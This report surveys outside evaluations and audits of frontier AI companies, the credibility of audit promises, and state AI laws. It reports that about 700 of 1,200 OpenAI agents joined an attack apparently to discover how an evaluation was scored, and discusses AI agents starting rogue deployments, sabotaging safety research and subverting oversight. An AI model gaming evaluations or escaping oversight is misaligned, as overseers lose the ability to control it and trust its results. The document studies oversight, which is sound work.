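METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) critiques Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that contributes to a catastrophe. METR received an unredacted draft of the report, a critique by Anthropic's own staff, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. About ten weeks later, METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought some of the reasoning might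 be overconfident. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues in its report.

A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. METR understood that Anthropic would check only for confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. But the understanding was informal, and METR's findings were favourable, so the case doesn't show how Anthropic would have treated damning ones.

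METR came closest to testing adherence when it asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that such penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that they might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

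That would be a possible deviation for a company whose protocol forbids this kind of training, and a question from outside Anthropic led to its discovery. But Anthropic's own staff did the search, so METR learned only what they found.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to compare the checklist with what they believed. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal chat and let METR approach other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had completed one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies in it. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong and would say so, one interview with a random employee would have a 20% chance of revealing the error, and 15 interviews would have a 96% chance. Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues, for instance by being more comfortable with the company's position.

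METR also had to rely on Anthropic's word about whistleblowing. It asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents behind it, and Anthropic replied that it had received no sabotage-related reports of noncompliance with its safety framework. An auditor would have asked to see the records of the reporting channel. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. The difficulty probably depends heavily on the precautions Anthropic takes, and METR wrote that current systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage if a company took none. The risk argument therefore needs evidence that staff take these precautions, but METR did not test whether they did.

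In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. That month METR also published a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring, which helps assess whether the monitoring is adequate but not whether staff follow the rules.

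The third review was more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show whether this was true, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer the survey offered was a chance of less than 50% within three months. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the risk could still have been anywhere from zero to nearly 50%.

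Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question that way, so Anthropic's statement was inaccurate. METR published a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the statement.

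METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. For an insurer, METR's finding about the evidence would have been more useful than its agreement with Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. The mistake about the survey is the sort of gap between a company's records and its reports that an auditor looks for. METR found it in an argument about capability, and had only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five.

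### An assessment of four companies

In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR made its own assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment" and keep it going despite the companies' defences. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

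The assessment covered each company's internal use of AI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It was more like an audit than a pre-release test of one model is, because it covered a period of time and METR designed it to be repeated. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public material. METR's summary mentions no test of how consistently staff carried out the monitoring the companies described.

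Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish, but none could veto the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. It noted redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

The largest weakness was that a company could withdraw for any reason before approving the release of its information, and METR would not mention the withdrawal. So readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part, saw a bad private report and left. An audit contract for the coding agent should require the auditor to announce any withdrawal, so that the insurer can draw its own conclusion.

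METR openly acknowledged that depending on the companies' goodwill affected its report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a buyer choosing between two suppliers would want them. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing public suggests that they are wrong. Still, the omissions all favour the companies, so the report probably makes them look somewhat better than the evidence METR saw would.

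### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack after it happened. On 26 August, METR published its findings on how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

An investigation can reveal more about a single failure than an audit can, because investigators know that something went wrong and can trace it through the logs, but it shows little about ordinary days. METR and Redwood did not compare OpenAI's conduct over several months with a written protocol, and the week they examined at OpenAI's request did not include the June alert after which staff let the run continue. An insurer that wanted to know how often OpenAI's staff let runs continue after such alerts would need an audit of all the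 alerts from that spring and summer, including those that led to no incident.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic

Evaluators gained much broader access in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. A Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, says the six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

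Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits to evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but generally tries to share such details when they really matter. For the same reason, METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work.

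The exclusion of customer data would matter most for an audit of the coding agent, because a company could use it to keep sessions out of the sample instead of replacing the customer data in them with codes.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
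2. In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval.
3. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR was its only member in October.

In the upper two tiers, Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report. Redactions at METR must fall into narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, but not what Anthropic removed. This is a clear improvement on the general veto of the spring. It came after some resistance. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

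Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is comparable, but Anthropic selected METR and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

### The first reports from the autumn

On 5 November METR published two documents about Anthropic, one of each kind. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR built its own case about how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it. The assessment is still the best available example of what an evaluator with deep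 access can do and publish.

According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the newsletter-style site Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic without payment. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

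Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing what drives the speed-up would show others how to achieve it and so increase the risks that worry METR.

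His argument is reasonable for this subject, but it has a serious drawback. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Even the published figures depend on the method chosen. Scores on Anthropic's version of a common capability index grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR also reported that staff with the most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In May, METR had doubted that employees can judge such effects accurately.

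Redactions should be less of a problem in an audit of whether a company followed its protocol. A company can justify redacting a list of the training methods that worked because competitors could use it to train better models. It would need a different justification for redacting the fact that staff reviewed 31 flags late, since that would hardly help a competitor.

The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), critiqued that section of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

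A disagreement of this kind can affect whether a company follows its own policy. If the policy requires safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, and the company wrongly judges that a model is below it, staff may skip the safeguards while following every rule they believe applies. An auditor who accepted the company's judgement would find no deviation. METR's finding shows why somebody has to check the judgements that decide which rules apply, though it is far from an accusation that Anthropic broke its policy.

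### OpenAI's four outside assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The access depends on the question each assessor is asked to answer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it can include saved versions of models from training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the researchers responsible. OpenAI assigned the work as follows:

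- **Apollo Research**, which studies deception by AI models, assesses whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- **METR** looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A second assessment covers OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a research lab, looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
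- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, analyses them during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

The terms for Apollo are the best known. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the blog thezvi, quotes them at length. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

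A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls its confirmation an "attestation", a term also used for the unrelated signed statements that hardware produces. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

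For the coding agent, this rule would not affect the finding about the emergency override, because the permissions log supports it without any interview. But if an employee says that reviewers close some flags unread, the auditor would need to test this separately or ask the company to confirm an embarrassing fact. The rule does protect the company from rumours and honest misunderstandings. A better compromise might let the auditor publish a statement that several employees made independently, as long as the statement is marked as unconfirmed.

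Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors, but argues that it does not meet Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. His first objection seems right on the published terms. METR's team at Anthropic can look beyond any one question, whereas an assessor who receives only the records relevant to one question is less likely to find a problem nobody thought to ask about.

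The first difficulty appeared within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. If so, Apollo's right to publish the limits of its work will matter a good deal, because readers could at least learn what prevented it from reaching an answer.

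Two parts of this programme come close to checking whether OpenAI follows its own procedures. Apollo will assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and METR will examine monitoring records from the training run. Both groups might notice that the records are incomplete, but they are assessing how the models behaved and, in METR's case, whether monitors caught it. Neither has said that it will measure how often OpenAI's staff depart from a written procedure.

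### How far this is from a regular audit

A regular audit of a deployment protocol would check a company's conduct over a stated period against written conditions, using records the auditor selects, and count the deviations. None of the published exercises did this. The 2025 checklist and the correction to the staff survey come closest, but in both cases METR was checking statements in a safety argument.

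Leading evaluators' access and publication rights have improved quickly. In a little over a year, they went from a single employee interview to a team with desks inside the company, and from general vetoes over what they published to redactions they can criticise in public. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest of their four assurance levels, before any evaluator had announced access like METR's at Anthropic. METR's access there now resembles their second level or better, but whether its conclusions will reach that level depends on what it tests.

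The evaluators had a good reason to test how capable models were before turning to adherence. METR had few staff, and adherence matters little when a model is too weak to do serious harm. That reason is getting weaker. In early 2026, METR found that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, and it expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

A shortage of labour is probably not the main obstacle either, since even a small evaluator could audit one protocol. But it would need a protocol as specific as the invented company's five conditions, and real companies have mostly published broader commitments. It would also need a mandate to count deviations and to repeat the audit. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, which would be a start on regular checks, but that assessment is of risk rather than of whether a company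 follows its protocol.

The exercises compare as follows:

| Exercise | Question | Access | Who could block or cut publication | Finding | Did it test adherence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance reviews promised by Anthropic and G42 | Does the company follow its safety framework? | Not known | Not known | Apparently none published | It would have |
| METR's 2025 pilot review | Does Anthropic's case on sabotage hold up? | Unredacted report, written answers, one staff interview | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing | Risk low; some reasoning possibly overconfident | No, though the checklist exposed one doubtful answer |
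| METR's March 2026 reviews | The same, for Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Unclear | Evidence generally clear | No, it reviewed claims |
| METR's May 2026 review | Is the risk from automated research very low? | Supplementary documents, summaries of staff follow-ups | Anthropic held a veto and did not use it | Conclusion right, evidence inadequate | No, it reviewed claims |
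| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Could internal agents at four companies start a rogue deployment? | Internal models, information on use and monitoring | No veto; companies could redact or leave silently | Small ones plausible, highly robust ones not | No, it built its own case on risk |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | What did the agents do, and why? | Logs of the incident | Unclear | About 700 of 1,200 agents took part | No, it investigated one failure |
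| METR's November 2026 assessment | How far is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Internal data, about fifteen interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Progress about twice as fast | No, it built its own case on speed |
| METR's November 2026 review | Does Anthropic's August case on automated research hold up? | Private version of the risk report, other internal data | Anthropic could redact | Risk low; a threshold plausibly crossed | Only indirectly, through the threshold |
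| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | What are the risks, incidents and practices? | Similar to an employee's | No veto; redactions in set categories | No report so far | It could, but has announced no such test |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Might models subvert oversight, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions and decline to confirm staff statements | None yet; Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot | Not directly |
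| METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Are training, tests and monitoring sound? | Depends on the question | Unclear | None yet | Not directly |

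## What makes a promise to be audited credible

Anthropic and G42 both promised outside compliance reviews, but neither appears to have published one. According to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed its pilot within three weeks of announcing it. There may be good explanations, but promising an audit also creates what economists call a commitment problem. The company gains trust as soon as it makes the promise, while most of the burden comes later, when the auditor arrives. By then the company may do better by narrowing, delaying or cancelling the audit.

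Suppose the invented company promises in January that its coding agent will undergo an external audit in September, with a published result. Customers and insurers believe it, and over the following months the company gains $6 million from new contracts and lower premiums. The audit will cost $1 million. The company estimates a 25% chance that the auditor will find serious deviations, which would cost it another $8 million in lost business. The expected cost of keeping the promise is 1 + 0.25 × 8 = $3 million, so the company expects to end up $3 million ahead and can make the promise sincerely.

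By September it has already earned the $6 million, and its managers know roughly what the records look like. Calling the audit off would cause some embarrassment, worth $0.5 million. The costs still to come, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Records are clean | Records show serious deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1 | 9 |
| Call it off | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Calling off the audit is cheaper in both cases. Customers who can work this out in January won't believe the promise, so the company never gets the $6 million and therefore has its own reason to make the promise hard to break.

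The company could start by paying the auditor in advance, with no refund. Going ahead would then cost nothing more if the records are clean, but it would still cost $8 million if they are not, so the company would hold the audit only if they are clean. Its customers could agree to allow 60 days for repairs before they leave, which might cut the loss from a bad report to $3 million. The company could also deposit $3 million with a third party, which would pay the money to customers if the audit did not take place. With these measures in place, canceling the audit would cost $3.5 million and going ahead would cost at most $3 million, so the company would keep its promise whatever the records contain. Without the 60 days, the deposit would have to be at least $7.5 million.

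Customers may also treat a cancelled audit as evidence of bad records. Suppose 25% of companies have bad records and always cancel, while companies with clean records cancel 10% of the time for innocent reasons. A cancellation then raises the probability that a company has bad records from 25% to 77%. If companies with clean records cancel 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 45%. Customers can't make this inference if a company can cancel without anyone noticing.

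### Pledges and schedules

The devices below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. A company can withdraw a public pledge on its own by making another announcement, and the consequence is mostly embarrassment. It may also face legal penalties. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* relays the argument that a public commitment could allow the FTC to punish a company that breaks it. That threat is stronger if the pledge is specific. A company could satisfy a promise of "regular independent assessments" in many ways, but if it promises an audit of the coding agent's five conditions every September, anyone can check in October whether it kept its promise.

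A fixed schedule lets people without inside information see when an audit is late. The company can still change the date by itself, though explaining the change would be awkward. It can also keep the date and shrink the audit, for example by leaving out tests of the emergency override. The schedule should therefore also list what the auditor will test.

### Letting the auditor publish

Homewood and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure after a review. The company can disclose nothing, say that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned follow-up actions. The nuclear industry uses the second level. Reviews by WANO, an association of nuclear operators, are confidential, but a plant may announce that it has had one.

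Confidentiality may encourage employees to speak openly, but a bare statement that a review took place tells an insurer nothing about the result.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company that wants to do more than the minimum publish the overall result and give key stakeholders a private summary. In their most thorough option, the public gets the summary and key stakeholders get the details. They mention insurers and investors only in a footnote, as others a company might consider. An insurer that wants the details should therefore make access to them a term of the policy.

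A company that writes the summary itself can leave out the worst findings, so Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer could write it, as often happens in finance. A contract can go further and let the auditor publish its conclusions on a set date without the company's approval. To get out of that clause, the company would have to either persuade the auditor to give up the right or break the contract and risk a lawsuit.

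The promise is weakest when the auditor's contract comes up for renewal. A company that disliked this year's report can leave the clause out of next year's contract, and an auditor who wants the work may accept. A multi-year contract postpones the problem, and publishing the clause means customers would notice if it were removed.

A right to publish is also worth less if the company can remove the substance of the report by redacting it or refusing the auditor's requests. The auditor should be free to list the redactions and refusals publicly. For example, it might report that it asked for 14 sets of records and received 11, and that all three refusals concerned the override. The company could still refuse requests, but its customers would know that it had. Homewood and colleagues warn that readers may suspect that redactions hide bad findings. Terms like METR's at Anthropic, which let the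 evaluator say whether redactions were justified, would help address that suspicion.

### The board and consequences fixed in advance

The main benefit of having the auditor report directly to an independent committee of the board is that managers can't keep a bad result from the directors, who have authority over them. The committee can also order repairs, which readers of a published report can't do. But the full board can usually replace the committee's members or narrow its task. This is easy if one founder controls the board, and harder if a director is willing to resign in public. For an insurer, a committee whose discussions stay private is weaker evidence than a published report.

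A company can also decide before the audit what it will do about a bad result. Homewood and colleagues compare three policies: carry on regardless, delay certain actions (such as training or releasing a model) until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Even their most thorough option requires compliance only in key areas. They worry that stricter rules would be expensive and make employees resent the reviews.

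They also let the company decide whether it agrees with a reviewer's finding before it delays anything. This is sensible when the reviewer is mistaken, but it lets the company avoid the consequence by disputing the finding. For the coding agent, a better rule might be that if more than 1% of listed actions lacked prior approval, the agent can't change access permissions until the auditor confirms the problem is fixed. If the company disputed the figure, a third party would decide within ten days, and the agent would stay restricted in the meantime.

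Management could still ignore the rule, but would face more pressure to follow it if the auditor could tell others. A fixed consequence therefore works best when the auditor also has the right to publish its findings.

Harsh consequences also make avoiding the audit more tempting. In the earlier example, the company made its promise credible with a deposit of $3 million. Suppose that after a bad report, the restriction on the agent would cost the company another $4 million. Going ahead with bad records would now cost $7 million and calling off the audit only $3.5 million, so the company would call it off. The simplest remedy is to restrict the agent if the report is either bad or late. Calling off the audit would then cost $7.5 million, so the company would go ahead.

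### Customers, insurers and investors

A company can't waive a penalty that it owes to somebody else. It has to renegotiate, pay, or do without that party's business.

Customers can write the audit into their purchase contracts. A customer with no comparable supplier probably won't cancel over a missing report, even if the contract allows it. A 10% price cut for each month the report is late is a more credible penalty, because the customer gains by enforcing it. To escape the price cut, the company would have to bargain with each customer separately.

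The contract also has to specify which audit it means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who did the assessment, whether the assessors had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Without those details in the contract, the company could deliver a favourable report on its office network and claim to have met the requirement.

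Smaller customers can't write their own specifications, so a standard product would help them. Desai describes a joint offering by AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of agents. A customer could require it in one line but would still need to check whether the tests cover the agent's actual protocol. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she benefits when buyers demand it. She warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford an expensive process.

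An insurer could end its cover for the coding agent if the auditor's report does not arrive by 30 September. The strength of that threat depends on other insurers. If a competitor offers the same cover without an audit for $200,000 more, which is less than the price of the audit, the company can save money by switching. A very large developer might go without insurance. Avoiding the audit becomes much harder if customers require the company to stay insured by an insurer that demands it, because dropping the policy would then put the customer contracts at risk.

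Investors' interests are more mixed. They may want to know about a dangerous weakness before they buy shares, but once they own them, a bad report could lower the shares' value. A lender is probably a more reliable enforcer. It gains little if a rushed launch succeeds and may lose its money if the agent does serious damage, so it has reason to demand early repayment if the company misses an audit.

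### The White House accord

The broadest promise of outside audits so far is a one-page accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
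2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external teams and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The wording about the external auditor comes surprisingly close to describing an audit of adherence. Checking whether a control operates as intended means testing its operating effectiveness, which outside evaluators of AI companies have rarely done. But each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a control is to review flags "in a timely manner", an auditor could hardly conclude that the company had failed to follow it.

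The accord has few of the stronger devices for making a promise credible. It is voluntary, and according to the National Law Review, a legal news site, it has no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it. It also sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or duty to publish. The board committee has no instructions for handling a serious problem. As Desai points out, two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might even hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them.

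The Cato Institute sees an advantage in letting companies choose their auditors, since this avoids the usual problems of government licensing. This freedom makes it easier to start quickly, but it also recreates the conflict of interest that spoiled the audits in Gujarat.

The companies added dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. According to a White House statement quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then too. The dates make delays easier to notice, but the order is odd, because a company could hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor would test, and the committee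 could meet before any testing has been done.

Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. Common standards would make the audits easier to compare. But if the industry writes them alone, it may set them at a level every member can already meet.

Any company can leave the accord without asking the others. Trump called it "morally binding", so the consequences of leaving would be mostly political, though the FTC might also act. The accord may still have had some effect. In November, according to ITPro, OpenAI said its agreements with four outside assessors supported its commitments under the accord. The signatories also wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. A company that expects such a law has less to gain by dropping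 its audits now.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

A company can withdraw a stronger-sounding promise, as Anthropic did. It published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February 2026 and called a voluntary framework, no longer included this pledge.

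In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund discuss two main reasons for the change. The first is a collective action problem. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden while its rivals carry on, so the pause may do little to reduce the overall danger. The second is a perverse incentive. If crossing a threshold means stopping work, staff have a strong reason to conclude that their model hasn't crossed it. Both arguments have some merit. The incentive problem is especially relevant where thresholds depend on judgement, as in Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

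Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that it was responsible for this.

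One reader wrote in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and had invited him to hold Anthropic to it. The written terms, however, allowed a withdrawal. This is one person's recollection, but an insurer should rely only on the written terms, because employees can describe a promise as firmer than it is.

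Other critics objected to what replaced the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He credited the old policy with stronger safeguards and with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but added that Anthropic had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said in a remark quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

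The pledge had the same weakness as the promised audit in the example. It brought Anthropic trust while a pause was a distant possibility, but Anthropic could withdraw it without any outside party's consent once a pause might become expensive, and no customer held a deposit. Anthropic did at least withdraw it openly. If it had kept the pledge but quietly interpreted the thresholds more loosely, an insurer would have kept relying on a promise that no longer constrained Anthropic much.

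The collective action argument is a much weaker reason to abandon an audit than to abandon a pause. A company that pauses could lose its place in the market, while an audit is a relatively small burden. The argument about incentives applies better to audits. If a bad finding automatically stops a launch, an engineer has more reason to hide late reviews from the auditor.

### Which revisions weaken a promise

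Before Karnofsky defended Anthropic's change, his *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) made a general case for commitments that companies can revise. He argues that nuclear regulators can focus on a limited set of accidents that damage the reactor core, but the risks of AI are broader and vaguer. Good evidence about some of these risks may not exist until dangerous systems do, and mature practices could take decades to develop. Meanwhile, companies release products early and improve them as they learn.

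Karnofsky wants AI companies to treat safety commitments as first versions to try out and correct. He thinks critics should complain less about a lack of rigour. It would be more useful to ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists open questions and eventually resolves them. Companies that can never change a promise will hesitate to make one, and may make no commitments at all.

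This is a good argument for revising a protocol. If the coding agent becomes fast enough to do serious damage in an hour, the 24-hour limit on reviewing flags should change, and a company that could not change it would have to follow a bad rule or break it. But the argument applies less well to the promise of an audit. Deciding whether an auditor may publish its findings or see the review queue does not take decades of research. Some details, such as how to protect customers' data, need experiment, but a company can try different methods without giving up the audit.

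An insurer can therefore accept many changes to the five conditions while being suspicious of those that reduce what outsiders can check. The company keeps its promise if it replaces its monitor, explains why and lets the auditor test the new one. But if it removes the auditor's access to the queue, outsiders can't tell whether its reason was genuine, even if it sounds plausible.

The timing of a change to the protocol also affects credibility. Suppose the company extends the time limit for reviews from 24 to 36 hours. If it announces this three months ahead, the auditor has time to test both limits side by side. If it announces this a week before a report that would have shown 15% of reviews to be late, it seems to be changing the limit to avoid a bad result.

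Anthropic's revisions differ in the same way. In announcing an earlier update, in 2024, Anthropic promised a more flexible approach to assessing risk but kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Flexible assessment can also weaken a promise, since it gives the company more room to decide that its safeguards are adequate. But version 3.0 removed the consequence, which left outsiders with less to hold the company to. Anthropic updated the policy again in May 2026, in keeping with Karnofsky's advice to revise often.

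A company could keep most of the benefits of revision if any change that loosens the protocol or the terms of the audit took effect only after the next report is out. Managers who expect a bad report could then no longer avoid it by changing the rules first. Changes that tighten the protocol could apply at once. Some changes do both, such as a new monitor that catches more data theft but misses more sabotage, so the auditor would have to decide whether to treat each change as loosening or tightening.

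## Laws that require outside audits

A law can require a company to be audited even if the company withdraws its own promise to be. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all adopted rules for developers of the most capable AI models. Of these, only Illinois requires regular independent audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, starting in 2028.

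A duty to publish a framework, a duty to follow it and a duty to have an outsider check compliance are easy to confuse. Suppose the invented company publishes a framework that includes the 24-hour limit on reviewing flagged sessions, and its staff then miss the limit on 15% of flags. The company has met a duty to publish the framework but broken a duty to follow it. If no law requires an independent check, the authorities will probably learn of the breach only from a whistleblower, an incident or the company itself.

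### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations. Its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. The framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, but the company doesn't have to hire an auditor.

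California also prohibits these companies from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. This lets the attorney general sue a company that lies, but it doesn't provide a routine way to discover the lie.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles California's law. It carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither New York nor California requires the annual independent audits that Illinois does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

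### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a framework, and every year it must hire a third party to audit its compliance with these requirements. The audit therefore has to cover whether the developer follows its framework.

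The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

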